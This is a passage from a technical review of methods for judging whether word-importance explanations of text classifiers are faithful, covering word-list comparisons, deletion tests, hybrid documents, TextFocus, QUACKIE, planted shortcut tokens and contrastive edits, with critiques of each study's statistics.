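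| LRP | 0.59 / 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.25 / 0.29 / 0.31 | 0.44 / 0.58 / 0.53 |
| Hierarchical Attention | 0.16 / 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.09 / 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.27 / 0.28 |

LRP has the highest kappa by 0.01 under WGA and Hybrid, and ties with three other methods under MILP. Khaleel and colleagues write that LRP performed best on all three measures, but DeepLIFT had the same precision under WGA and Hybrid and higher precision under MILP. They also call the differences marginal and the top methods comparable, which is a better interpretation of the results.

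Even LRP's small lead may not be real. With about 2,130 sentences of 20 words each, the sampling error of a kappa near 0.59 is roughly 0.005 if the words are independent, and more if they aren't. Rounding alone can make a difference of 0.002 look like 0.01. Retraining the network from different random numbers would also change both the explanations and the WGA labels. Khaleel and colleagues report no repeated runs or confidence intervals, so we can't tell whether LRP would lead again.

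The network's single convolutional layer is also a reason to expect a near tie, because it leaves little room for the methods to differ. LRP can reduce to gradient times input, as Shrikumar and colleagues noted, and DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients often give similar scores when a network is close to linear between the baseline and the text. A deeper network might separate the four methods, but this experiment can't show how they would rank.

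Saliency maps and attention score lower by far too much for noise to explain, and the methods rank in the same order under all three sets of labels. Saliency maps may score lower partly because the sign of the gradient was ignored. If Khaleel and colleagues ranked words by the size of the gradient, as is usual, the marked words would include some that counted against the label, and these are errors when compared with the lists.

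The low rank of Hierarchical Attention is harder to interpret because the method is a classifier with its own attention layers, so its scores presumably describe a different network from the one the other five methods explained. If that network relied on different words, even a faithful explanation of it would match the labels poorly. Khaleel and colleagues report no accuracy for either network. They point out that other studies had already found attention unreliable as an explanation, which makes the low rank believable, but the difference between the networks could still account for it.

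They also use the table to judge the labels, remarking that MILP performs about half as well as WGA with a quarter of the training data. But the same kappa can't be used to judge both the labels and the explanations. If the labels are the standard, a kappa of 0.25 means that the explanations are poor, and concluding that MILP's labels are poor requires already trusting the explanations. The amount of training data also can't fully explain the difference, since Hybrid used 7,000 documents, nearly as many as WGA, and the top methods still scored about 0.15 lower against Hybrid's labels than against WGA's.

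The table of results lists 8,000 documents for WGA, but the training split has only about 6,400. The training and validation sets together hold about 8,500, so perhaps Khaleel and colleagues used both. That would do little harm to the comparison, but it would be more serious if they had used test sentences to build the lists.

### How many words the lists mark

Khaleel and colleagues don't report how many words each list marks in a typical sentence, but their results allow a rough estimate. If they pooled the counts over all test sentences, kappa, precision $P$ and recall $R$ together determine the share $s$ of words that the labels mark:

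$$s=\frac{2PR-\kappa(P+R)}{2R(1-\kappa)}$$

For LRP under WGA, this gives $(0.907-0.797)/0.517$, or about 0.21. The results for the six methods imply shares of 15 to 22 per cent for WGA, 14 to 21 per cent for Hybrid and 6 to 7 per cent for MILP. The six estimates for each list should be equal, but they differ by more than rounding can explain, so Khaleel and colleagues may have averaged over sentences instead of pooling them. The estimates are therefore crude, but the difference between MILP and the other two is large. In a 20-word sentence, WGA and Hybrid mark three or four words and MILP marks little more than one, which fits MILP's requirement of at least one listed word per document.

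An explanation that marked words at random would have a precision equal to the share $s$, which is about 0.06 for MILP's labels and nearer 0.2 for WGA's. Under MILP, Grad-CAM's precision of 0.29 is almost five times the random level, while attention's 0.13 is only about twice that level.

The estimates also suggest that the number of words an explanation marked changed with the labels it was compared against. LRP seems to have marked about 19 per cent of the words when WGA was the standard and 7 per cent when MILP was. A fixed threshold would have produced the same marks both times. Khaleel and colleagues describe no rule for turning scores into marks, but if they matched the number of marks to the number of words labelled important, they gave every explanation method information that a developer with a new document would not have.

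### Removing the listed words

The final experiment was a deletion test, applied to the lists instead of to an explanation method. From each film-review sentence in the test set, Khaleel and colleagues removed every word on the list for its class and measured what they call relative confidence:

$$\text{relative confidence}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_d\left(y_d-\frac{\max(0,\,y_d-\hat y_d)}{y_d}\right)$$

Here $y_d$ is the classifier's confidence in its label for the full sentence $d$, and $\hat y_d$ is its confidence in the same label after the removal. The fraction is the drop in confidence as a share of the original confidence. If confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the drop is a quarter of the original, and the sentence contributes 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55.

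With nothing removed, the fraction is zero, so the measure equals the average confidence, 0.75. The fall from 0.75 is the average share of confidence lost. The last two columns below use the rough estimates of list size.

| List removed | Relative confidence | Fall | Words removed from a 20-word sentence | Fall per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.52 | 0.23 | 3 to 4 | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| MILP | 0.57 | 0.18 | about 1.2 | about 0.15 |
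| Hybrid | 0.61 | 0.14 | 3 to 4 | 0.04 to 0.05 |

Khaleel and colleagues call Hybrid second best and MILP worst. By their own measure the two should be swapped, because a lower relative confidence means a more important set of words. They also report MILP's fall as 0.17, but subtracting the rounded figures gives 0.18.

The number of words removed could change the ranking again. Removing more words usually lowers confidence further, which gives long lists an advantage. Khaleel and colleagues say that the best list causes the largest fall with the fewest words, but they give no word counts. If the estimates above are even roughly right, removing one of MILP's words lowers the classifier's confidence about twice as much, on average, as removing one of WGA's. Comparing the fall per word somewhat favors short lists, since the first few words removed tend to matter most. A fair test would remove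 the same number of words for each list.

The experiment would also need to remove random words for comparison. Because of the maximum in the formula, a rise in a sentence's confidence counts as no change, while a fall counts in full. Suppose two sentences start at 0.80, and deleting irrelevant words moves one to 0.90 and the other to 0.70. Average confidence hasn't changed, but the measure falls by 0.06. Deleting three or four arbitrary words from a 20-word sentence would therefore produce some fall too. Khaleel and colleagues conclude that the listed words significantly affect confidence, and they are probably right, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the 0.23 is specific to those words.

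The definition has two further faults. Khaleel and colleagues say that relative confidence lies between 0 and 1, but if the classifier's confidence in a sentence drops from 0.60 to 0.12, a loss of 80 per cent, that sentence contributes −0.20. They also define $y_d$ only for correctly labelled sentences but $n$ as the total number of documents. If $n$ includes the sentences that the classifier got wrong, the starting value of 0.75 mixes confidence with accuracy. A classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time with a confidence of 0.94 would also produce 0.75. Neither fault changes the order of the three lists.

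### What later studies did instead

No one seems to have published a replication of these experiments or a later comparison of explanation methods that uses IDC's labels. Khaleel and colleagues put their code online, so another group could at least repeat the film-review comparison with several training runs and random explanations.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had included random explanations in their tests with human judges in 2019, so the idea was not new in 2022. Those tests, like the comparisons with human marks in ERASER, also undercut the claim by Khaleel and colleagues that IDC was the first way to evaluate explanations without relying on classification accuracy.

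Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, combined measurements with user studies and found that explanations based on word scores reflected the classifier more accurately than explanations based on rules. Their comparison also included two random explainers, one that generates rules and one that generates importance scores. The study can't confirm or overturn IDC's ranking because it tested only methods that work without access to the inside of the network, a group that includes LIME and SHAP but none of IDC's six methods.

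Rogov and Loukachevitch, in *Evaluating the Performance of Interpretability Methods in Text Categorization Task*, also avoid human marks but need no word lists. They assume that a good explanation consists of words close in meaning to the name of the category. For each of an explanation's top $N$ words, they measure the similarity between the word's vector and the vector for the category name, $\text{rel}(w_j)$, and give more weight to words near the top:

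$$\text{DCG}=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\text{rel}(w_j)}{\log(1+j)}$$

Each score is a fraction of the value for the best possible ordering of the document's words, so 1 is perfect. The classifier was BERT, and the texts were newsgroup posts and abstracts of academic articles. LIME had the highest average on both collections with each of three kinds of word vector. On the newsgroup posts with GloVe vectors, for example, LIME scored 0.630, SHAP 0.600 and attention 0.520. Attention came last in five of the six comparisons, which fits its low rank in IDC, although it was sometimes less than 0.01 below SHAP on the academic abstracts.

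The paper's own example gives reason to doubt the measure. In a post about baseball, LIME's top ten words included "not", "of", "are" and "is", along with "maine" and "hall" from the writer's address. SHAP's top ten included "catcher", "mound", "pitchers", "inning" and "ball". LIME still scored higher with GloVe vectors, 0.77 to 0.74, but SHAP scored higher with Sentence-BERT vectors, 0.93 to 0.75. So the choice of word vectors can reverse the result for a single document, and a list with six irrelevant words in ten can score above three quarters of the maximum.

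## Judging explanations on texts whose decisive words are known by construction

Human marks, word lists and category names don't show which words a classifier used in a particular document. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the test texts themselves. For example, they can add an invented word to thousands of training reviews and base the reviews' labels on it. A classifier that learns this rule has to use the word, so a good explanation has to mark it.

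The advantage of this standard is that the tester knows where the evidence is because she put it there. Like a deletion test, it needs no human-marked words, but it leaves no gaps in the texts. The answer is also specific to each text, whereas an entry on a word list applies wherever the word occurs. In some designs, the tester can train a second classifier without the evidence to confirm that the first one depends on it.

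With constructed ground truth, an explanation can also get credit for a reason that no reader would think of. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, describe a newsgroup post by someone named Kolstad. The name occurs 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a classifier probably learns it as a sign of that topic. LRP marked the name in this post but the human annotator didn't, so the mark counts as a mistake when scored against human marks. It would count as correct if a tester had planted the name.

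### Joining sentences from different documents

Poerner and colleagues built test texts, which they call hybrid documents, from ordinary labelled ones. They split the test documents into sentences, shuffled the sentences and joined them ten at a time. Each sentence kept the label of the document it came from. A classifier then labelled the joined text, and an explanation method scored every word for that label. The method earned a hit if its highest-scoring word came from a document with the same label:

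$$\text{hit}(x)=\mathbf{1}\big[y(w^*)=\hat y(x)\big]$$

Here $\hat y(x)$ is the classifier's label for the joined text, $w^*$ is the highest-scoring word and $y(w^*)$ is the label of the document it came from. The share of hits is called pointing game accuracy, after a similar test for images. In one joined text that the classifier assigned to Middle East politics, gradient length scored "denominational" highest, but that word came from a post about religion, so this was not a hit.

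The texts were Yelp reviews with two sentiment labels and newsgroup posts with 20 topics. Poerner and colleagues discarded a joined text if none of its sentences had the label that the classifier predicted for the whole text. This removed less than 0.1 per cent of the Yelp texts but 14 to 20 per cent of the newsgroup texts. The table gives the results for two of their five networks, the convolutional network and the LSTM, which reads a text word by word and keeps a running memory.

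| Explanation method | Yelp, LSTM | Yelp, convolutional | Newsgroups, LSTM | Newsgroups, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Gradient length | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
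| Random word | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The random scores are high on Yelp because there are only two labels and the classifier tends to choose the label most of the sentences have. Gradient length did no better than chance there. It has no sign, so its top word may be the strongest evidence for the other label, and a joined text contains plenty of such evidence. Leave-one-out scored below chance on the convolutional network for Yelp. Ten sentences usually contain several words of praise or complaint, so deleting only one of them changes little.

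LIMSSE is Poerner and colleagues' own variant of LIME. It runs the classifier on 3,000 stretches of one to six consecutive words and fits a linear model to the outputs. This may suit the test unusually well, because a stretch that short often lies inside a single sentence, so the classifier's output on it reflects one source document. LRP and DeepLIFT scored nearly as well without this advantage.

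The weak point is the assumption that evidence for a label lies in sentences from documents with that label. A negative restaurant review might include "I loved the dessert". If the classifier calls the joined text positive because of "loved", an explanation that marks "loved" is right about the classifier but does not count as a hit. Poerner and colleagues accept that a positive review may contain negative passages and will almost certainly contain neutral ones. They advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously but defend using them to compare methods. Such comparisons seem reasonable for large differences, such as 0.79 against 0.25, but less so for small ones, such as 0.94 against 0.91.

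A hit also depends only on the highest-scoring word, which can be any word in the right sentence, even "the". Poerner and colleagues show a joined Yelp review where LRP and LIMSSE both got a hit, although LRP concentrated its scores on fewer words and gave the cleaner explanation.

### Scoring every word in a joined text

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, count all the scores instead of only the highest. Half of the sentences in their joined texts, which they call mosaics, come from a target class and half from other classes, in random order with a separator between them. They use only sentences that the classifier labels correctly when it sees them alone, which makes it more likely that the classifier has found evidence in each one.

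A good explanation of the target class should give positive scores to words in the target sentences and negative scores to words in the others. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of word $j$ in sentence $i$, $n_i$ the number of words in that sentence, and $T$ the set of target sentences. The positive and negative amounts in the target sentences are

$$P_T=\sum_{i\in T}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j\max(0,s_{ij}) \qquad N_T=\sum_{i\in T}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j\max(0,-s_{ij})$$

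and $P_O$ and $N_O$ are the same amounts in the other sentences. The score is the share of the total that has the right sign for its place:

$$\text{TextFocus}=\frac{P_T+N_O}{P_T+N_T+P_O+N_O}$$

Suppose $P_T$ is 0.30, $N_T$ is 0.10, $P_O$ is 0.05 and $N_O$ is 0.15. The score is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. Mariotti and colleagues' printed formula keeps the minus signs on the negative scores. With the same figures, it gives (0.30 − 0.15)/(0.30 − 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.15), or 1.5, which is impossible for a share. Their results behave like shares, so their software presumably used absolute values.

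Mariotti and colleagues checked that the score responds to what a classifier has learned. They applied Integrated Gradients to 2,000 mosaics of film-review sentences, once with a trained classifier and once with a network with random weights. The average score was 0.91 for the trained classifier and 0.51 for the random network. An explanation method that only picked out striking words, regardless of how the network used them, would have scored about the same both times.

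They also built mosaics by repeating one sentence several times, to see whether a word's rank changed with its position. The rankings of the copies had an average similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical, so position had little effect. In another check, they used sentences the classifier had mislabelled. The scores were lower and more variable, as expected if the evidence in such sentences often points to a different class.

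The comparison covered six explanation methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The mosaics had four sentences for the short texts but only two for the longer IMDB film reviews, because the classifier accepts at most 512 tokens.

| Explanation method | Film-review sentences | IMDB reviews | Tweets with six emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
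| Averaged gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Gradient SHAP approximates SHAP by averaging gradients at random points between a baseline and the text. Mariotti and colleagues rank Integrated Gradients first overall, which matches the results on two of the datasets, but LIME did slightly better on IMDB. They also warn that LIME's scores can change between runs because it deletes words at random.

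The four results near 0.5 mean that these methods assigned positive and negative scores almost regardless of where the evidence was. DeepLIFT's result is surprising because it did well on hybrid documents. Its baseline doesn't seem to explain the failure. Mariotti and colleagues tried five kinds of baseline token, and DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP often looked random with all of them, while Integrated Gradients did well with every one. The cause may be the network or the software, since DeepLIFT needs rules for each type of unit and the earlier test used no network like DistilBERT.

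A high TextFocus score is weak evidence that an explanation scores individual words correctly. An explanation that gave the same positive score to every word in the target sentences, and the same negative score to every word in the others, would score a perfect 1. Joined texts also differ from most of the whole reviews the classifier was trained on, because the opinion changes from line to line. This problem is milder than with deleted words, since the sentences are intact.

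### Finding the sentence that answers a question

*QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) identifies the decisive words in a passage without changing the passage. It uses question-answering data in which people wrote questions about a passage and marked where the answer appears, if the passage contains one. The classification task is to decide, for a fixed question, whether the passage contains the answer.

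Suppose a classifier must decide whether a passage answers the question "What is the capital of France?" If the passage includes the sentence "The capital of France is Paris," the classifier should say yes because of that sentence. The correct explanation is the whole sentence, since the word "Paris" alone doesn't show that the passage answers the question. Rychener and colleagues therefore score each sentence by the sum or the maximum of its word scores and check which sentence scores highest.

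The evaluation uses only passages that contain the answer and that the classifier labels correctly. A passage without the answer has no decisive sentence, and when the classifier misses the answer, the sentence containing it is not the reason for the label.

The benchmark has five sets of passages, two from Wikipedia and one each from the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews, with about five to nine sentences per passage. It comes with two classifiers, a RoBERTa model trained directly on the yes-or-no task and an ALBERT model trained to find answers, whose output gives the probability that an answer exists. Supplying them is sensible because a more accurate classifier could otherwise make an explanation method look better.

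The table shows how often the top sentence was the decisive one, in per cent, when Rychener and colleagues added up the word scores.

| Explanation method | Wikipedia, RoBERTa | Wikipedia, ALBERT | Reddit, RoBERTa | Reddit, ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 75 | 91 | 58 | 85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67 | 86 | 52 | 80 |
| LIME, 100 samples | 58 | 70 | 50 | 69 |
| SHAP, 100 samples | 55 | 66 | 49 | 65 |
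| LIME, 10 samples | 38 | 38 | 31 | 35 |
| Random | 25 | 25 | 17 | 16 |

Rychener and colleagues conclude that developers should use methods with access to the inside of the network when they can. The comparison doesn't quite support this, because LIME and SHAP ran on very few altered texts. The usual setting was 5,000, which the researchers estimated would take LIME alone close to 200 days on one graphics processor. Raising the number from 10 to 100 improved LIME's result by at least 20 points in nine of the ten combinations of passage set and classifier, so the gap between LIME and the gradient methods might shrink further with more altered texts. The results do show that gradient methods perform much better when computing time is limited.

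The gradient's lead may also depend on sentence length. Rychener and colleagues summed the gradient over the dimensions of each word's embedding, but they do not make clear whether they took absolute values first. If they did, long sentences would tend to get high totals, and a sentence that contains an answer may well be longer than its neighbours. Scoring each sentence by its highest word score instead of the sum of its word scores reduced the gradient's result on Wikipedia from 75 to 66 per cent for RoBERTa and from 91 to 81 per cent for ALBERT. A baseline that always chose the longest sentence would help to explain this drop.

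Rychener and colleagues tested their ground truth by deleting sentences. Keeping only the decisive sentence lowered the classifier's probability by 0.03 to 0.05 in most cases, and by 0.18 at worst. Removing that sentence lowered it by 0.54 to 0.73. They take this difference as evidence that the labels are accurate. But the RoBERTa classifier's probabilities are nearly all 0 or 1, so an average fall of 0.54 on Reddit means that it still predicted yes for about 46 per cent of the passages after the answer was removed. On the other four datasets, it did so for 32 to 44 per cent. The classifier may have used a second statement of the answer, or it may predict yes whenever a passage seems to be about the right subject. In either case, the sentence was enough for the label but not necessary, so an explanation that pointed elsewhere could have been correct.

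The benchmark's one secondary measure is also unreliable. It is the squared difference between the decisive sentence's score and the average score of the other sentences, divided by the variance of those other scores. Because the difference is squared, a decisive sentence scored far below the others does as well as one scored equally far above them. On Wikipedia with RoBERTa, the measure was 37.7 for random scores, slightly higher than the 37.3 for the gradient.

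### Planting words that decide the label

The designs so far locate a sentence. Zhou and Shah's inserted words, which they used to check their search for high deletion scores, give an answer at the level of single words. Bastings and colleagues turned the idea into a general procedure for developers who suspect that a classifier relies on a shortcut, such as a rating in a film review:

1. Choose a rule by which one or two words decide the label.
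2. Copy some texts from the dataset, insert the words at random positions and set the labels by the rule.
3. Add these texts to the original training data, making it 20 per cent larger, and train a classifier on the mixture. Train another on the original data alone.
4. Confirm that the first classifier learned the rule and that the second can't guess the labels without it.
5. Count how many of the planted words each explanation method ranks at the top.

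The three kinds of rule use invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, so no original example contradicts them. In the single-token rule, one token means positive and another means negative. In the token-in-context rule, those same tokens count only if a third token is also present. In the ordered-pair rule, both tokens are present and the label depends on which comes first. The two-token rules imitate ratings like "3 out of 10", in which "3" by itself means nothing.

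For the two-token rules, Bastings and colleagues also put single tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the labels. Otherwise a classifier could have treated any text with an unusual token as a special case.

For the confirmation in step 4, both sets of classifiers were tested on texts that all contain the planted words. The classifiers trained on the mixture were at least 99.7 per cent accurate, so they had learned the rule. Those trained without planted words got 50 per cent, which is chance, so the other words in those texts don't predict the label. Training on the mixture lowered accuracy on the original test texts by at most 0.6 points, averaged over the three rules, so the classifiers remained good at the ordinary task.

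This is better evidence about the classifier than any other design provides, but it is slightly incomplete for the two-token rules. A classifier that followed only the first token of a pair would also label every planted test text correctly, because the second token is always there. Placing single tokens in ordinary texts makes this less likely, and accuracy on those texts would show whether it was prevented.

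Bastings and colleagues measure success by mean rank and by precision at $k$, where $k$ is the number of planted words in the text. Zhou and Shah use the same precision measure in their test with planted words.

The mean rank is how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to find all the planted words. If an explanation ranks one of two planted words 1st and the other 13th, precision at 2 is 0.5 and the rank is 13, where the best possible rank is 2. The rank matters because a developer may look at the first five words but will not look at the first fifty.

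They ran the procedure on film-review sentences, IMDB reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, using each of the three rules with both BERT and an LSTM. For the nine combinations of dataset and rule, the table gives the average precision, calculated from their results, and the lowest precision.

| Explanation method | BERT, average | BERT, lowest | LSTM, average | LSTM, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
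| Gradient length | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Averaged gradient | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask (BERT) or unknown-word (LSTM) baseline | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

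Gradient length (the L2 gradient) nearly always found the planted words in BERT. On the LSTM, its precision was close to 0.5 for all six combinations with a two-token rule, which suggests that it usually found one token and missed the other. Bastings and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that BERT's residual connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

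Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. Gradient length and the averaged gradient are both computed from a word's gradient. If that gradient has two dimensions with the values 0.9 and −0.9, its length is about 1.27 but its average is 0, so averaging can hide a word that the output depends on heavily. On toxic comments, ranking words by gradient length put BERT's planted words within the first one or two places on average. A developer using the averaged gradient would have had to read 48 to 72 words down the ranking, depending on the rule.

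For Integrated Gradients on BERT, changing the baseline from padding to the mask symbol raised the average from 0.36 to 0.65. Explaining the probability instead of the raw class score lowered it to 0.46 with 1,000 steps along the line from the baseline. The number of steps made little difference. A developer who read only that Integrated Gradients had done badly on BERT would therefore not know whether her own version would do badly too.

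Success on an easy rule didn't carry over to a harder one either. On the LSTM, gradient times input had a precision of 1.0 for a single token on every dataset, but 0.35 for a token in context on IMDB reviews. Someone who tested only with single planted words, the simplest test to build, would have recommended a method that misses most two-word shortcuts in long reviews.

The planted tokens make the correct answer clear, but they are less realistic than real shortcuts. They appear in no ordinary text and predict the label perfectly, whereas a real shortcut is usually a familiar word that predicts the label most of the time and competes with other evidence. Bastings and colleagues tried one harder version, in which the rule always reversed the text's original label, and got very similar results. They ran each experiment only once, so the small differences in the table may not appear again in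 repeated runs, but the gap between 0.98 and 0.44 on BERT is far too large to be chance variation between runs.

### Labelling clinical texts by a rule

A tester who writes the labelling rule can let ordinary words decide the label. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2020) did this with sentences from MIMIC-III, a large collection of hospital records. The task was to recognise sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and the rule came from screening guidelines.

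The dataset included 50,000 documents, each assembled from 17 sentences. In each document, one sentence mentioned an infection, six mentioned signs of inflammation such as tachycardia (a fast heartbeat), and ten mentioned neither. Another 20,000 documents had no relevant sentences. A program then detected negations such as "no signs of infection". The label was "septic" if the infection and at least two signs of inflammation were not negated, which was true of 49 per cent of the documents. The correct explanation consisted of the medical keywords and any words that negated them.

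Sushil and colleagues trained LSTM classifiers on these documents. From each explanation, they took the top-scoring words, up to the number of correct words. For a classifier with 92.0 per cent accuracy, gradient times input found 50.2 per cent of the correct words, gradient length 38.2 per cent and the summed gradient 33.5 per cent. The figures were lower for two other classifiers, but the three methods ranked in the same order. Bastings and colleagues also found this order for LSTMs.

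The design solves the problem of artificial words and handles negation, which a fixed word list can't. But it determines only how the documents are labelled, and the classifier may have learned a different rule. A network with twice as many hidden units was nearly 5 points more accurate than the one above, yet its explanations matched the correct words about half as well. Sushil and colleagues infer that it used words outside the correct set. If so, its explanations scored lower even though nothing was wrong with them.

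Suppose a document mentions an infection and all six signs of inflammation, none of them negated. Under the rule, the infection and any two signs are enough for the label, so a classifier can ignore the other four signs, but an explanation must mark all six to match the standard. The standard also has smaller faults, as Sushil and colleagues point out. In "no signs of infection" it includes "signs" and "of", though "no" and "infection" would be enough, and it leaves out the punctuation that helps to show where a negation ends.

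### Adding and deleting a sentiment word

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* uses constructed texts to test whether SHAP and similar methods can identify which internal features of a language model, GPT-2 Small, carry the sentiment of a sentence. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the model's internal values into a long list of features, most of which are zero for any one sentence.

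The study uses 100 pairs of sentences that differ by one edit. Some edits append a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a sentence with no sentiment words, and others delete a sentence's only sentiment word. The features whose values change between the two versions represent the edit. The study tests whether an explanation gives these features higher scores than randomly chosen features that didn't change. It measures the probability that a changed feature outranks an unchanged one, which would be 0.5 if the scores were random.

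SHAP reached 0.792 when the edit added sentiment and 0.520 when it removed sentiment. The study suggests that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to notice. A simpler reason may be that SHAP scores only the words in the sentence, and the decisive word has been deleted. Word-importance explanations present the same difficulty to a developer who asks why a review was not labeled positive, since the answer may be a word that the reviewer never wrote.

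Such a test must be designed so that the answer isn't built into the explanation. SHAP compares a sentence with a baseline. The study used a fixed baseline from the training data, because using the original sentence would have made each feature's score proportional to how much the feature had changed, and the scores would have reproduced the answer automatically.

The study also checked whether the edits affected the model by comparing its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The preference moved in the expected direction for 70 per cent of the additions and 77 per cent of the deletions. In the remaining pairs, the change to the text was known, but it didn't have the expected effect on the model. Because the study scores internal features, it doesn't show how well SHAP would find the inserted word.

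### Exact answers and natural texts

The designs make different compromises between locating the evidence exactly and keeping the text natural.

| Design | Known answer | Text | Evidence that the classifier uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid documents | Sentences with the predicted label | Intact sentences in random order | At least one sentence has that label |
| TextFocus | Half of the sentences | Intact sentences with separators | Correct label for each sentence alone |
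| QUACKIE | One sentence | Unchanged | Deletion of the sentence and of the rest |
| Planted words | One or two words | Real text with invented tokens | Accuracy with and without planted training texts |
| Clinical rule | Keywords and negations | Real sentences in assembled documents | Accuracy on the labels |
| Sentiment edits | Internal features | Real sentence with one edit | Change in the model's next-word preference |

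Planted words are the most useful design for a developer looking for a forbidden or accidental cue, because she needs to know the word and not merely the sentence. She can also choose them to match the cue she suspects. Bastings and colleagues allow ordinary words as shortcuts if no training text contradicts the rule, so she could plant a rating or a person's name instead of an invented token. But she has to retrain her classifier on the altered data and hope that a method that explains the retrained one also works on the original. QUACKIE has a similar limit, since it judges explanation methods only on a task that few developers have. Hybrid documents and TextFocus work on her existing classifier without retraining, but they can't be used to check whether an explanation marked "magical" or "the".

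Poerner and colleagues avoid this compromise in their second test, which uses unchanged Wikipedia sentences cut off just before the verb. A classifier predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the verb has to agree with "link", so an explanation should give that word the highest score. A parser can find this word automatically in any number of sentences.

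When the LSTM predicted correctly, LRP ranked the subject as the most important word in 86 per cent of cases and DeepLIFT in 85 per cent. LIMSSE did so in 67 per cent, about the same as always choosing the last word before the verb. It runs the classifier on at most six words at a time, so it can't detect that a distant subject controls the verb, and in the example one version of it chose "editor". The subject isn't always the only relevant word, though. In "few if any events in history", the subject is "events", but "few" is also a good reason to expect a plural verb. Grammar doesn't single out one word as decisive for a text's topic or sentiment, so testers of ordinary text classifiers still have to insert the evidence themselves or settle for knowing which sentence contains it.

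## Important to the reader or important to the classifier

Few developers plant words in their training data. Most compare explanations with human marks or computed word lists, which share a weakness when used to test faithfulness. Human marks show which words would lead a person to the correct label, and computed lists are meant to resemble those marks. A faithful explanation identifies the words that the classifier used. If the classifier reaches the correct label using words that aren't marked or listed, a more faithful explanation can get a worse score.

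### A rating that outweighs the review

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) gives a real example. MiCE is a program that searches for a small, fluent edit that changes a classifier's label. The classifier was a RoBERTa model that labelled 95.9 per cent of IMDB film reviews correctly. One review praised the film's characters, comic moments and "outstanding acting", and ended with "7/10". MiCE changed only the rating, to "4/10", and the classifier labelled the edited review negative.

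To see whether this was a general pattern, Ross and colleagues looked at 902 reviews in which a very small edit had changed the label. When MiCE turned positive reviews negative, it removed "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" far more often than their frequency would predict. The same was true of "enjoyable", so the classifier also used ordinary words of opinion.

Changing the rating from 7 to 4 doesn't quite show that the classifier ignored the praise, because the change adds evidence for the opposite label, whereas deleting the rating would only remove evidence. The result shows that a low rating outweighs the praise, but the classifier might still have called the review positive with no rating.

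Suppose that a classifier uses only the rating in the invented review "A moving story with superb acting. 7/10". Method A marks "7", "/" and "10", and method B marks "moving" and "superb".

| Standard | Important words | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader who marks only the prose | moving, superb | 0/3 = 0 | 2/2 = 1 |
| A reader who also marks the rating | moving, superb, 7, /, 10 | 3/3 = 1 | 2/2 = 1 |
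| What the classifier used | 7, /, 10 | 3/3 = 1 | 0/2 = 0 |

If the reader marks only the prose, the correct explanation gets the lowest possible precision and the wrong one gets the highest. If the reader also marks the rating, both methods get the same precision. Recall then favours A by 3/5 to 2/5, but only because the rating counts as three words. If it counted as one, recall would favour B by 2/3 to 1/3.

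The reader's marks also stay the same when the classifier changes. Suppose the developer deletes all ratings from the training reviews, and the retrained classifier relies on "moving" and "superb". A method that correctly explained both classifiers would have a precision of 0 on the old one and 1 on the new one when scored against the first reader's marks. A method that marked words of praise in every review would score 1 both times without using either classifier. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same objection to all tests based on prior knowledge, because that knowledge doesn't depend on the model.

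It is harder to say how often readers and classifiers rely on different words. For 76 reviews, Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with those people had made to reverse the sentiment. On average, MiCE changed only about 30 per cent of the words that people had changed, although the edits were of similar size. Part of the mismatch may arise because there are many ways to reverse the sentiment of a long review. Two people might also change different words, so the figure would be more informative alongside a measure of how much different people's edits overlap.

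### Convincing people and describing the model

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that evaluators should test faithfulness separately from plausibility, which they define as how convincing an explanation is to people. Overlap with human marks is only an estimate of plausibility, because someone who marked just "superb" might find an explanation that highlights "moving" equally convincing.

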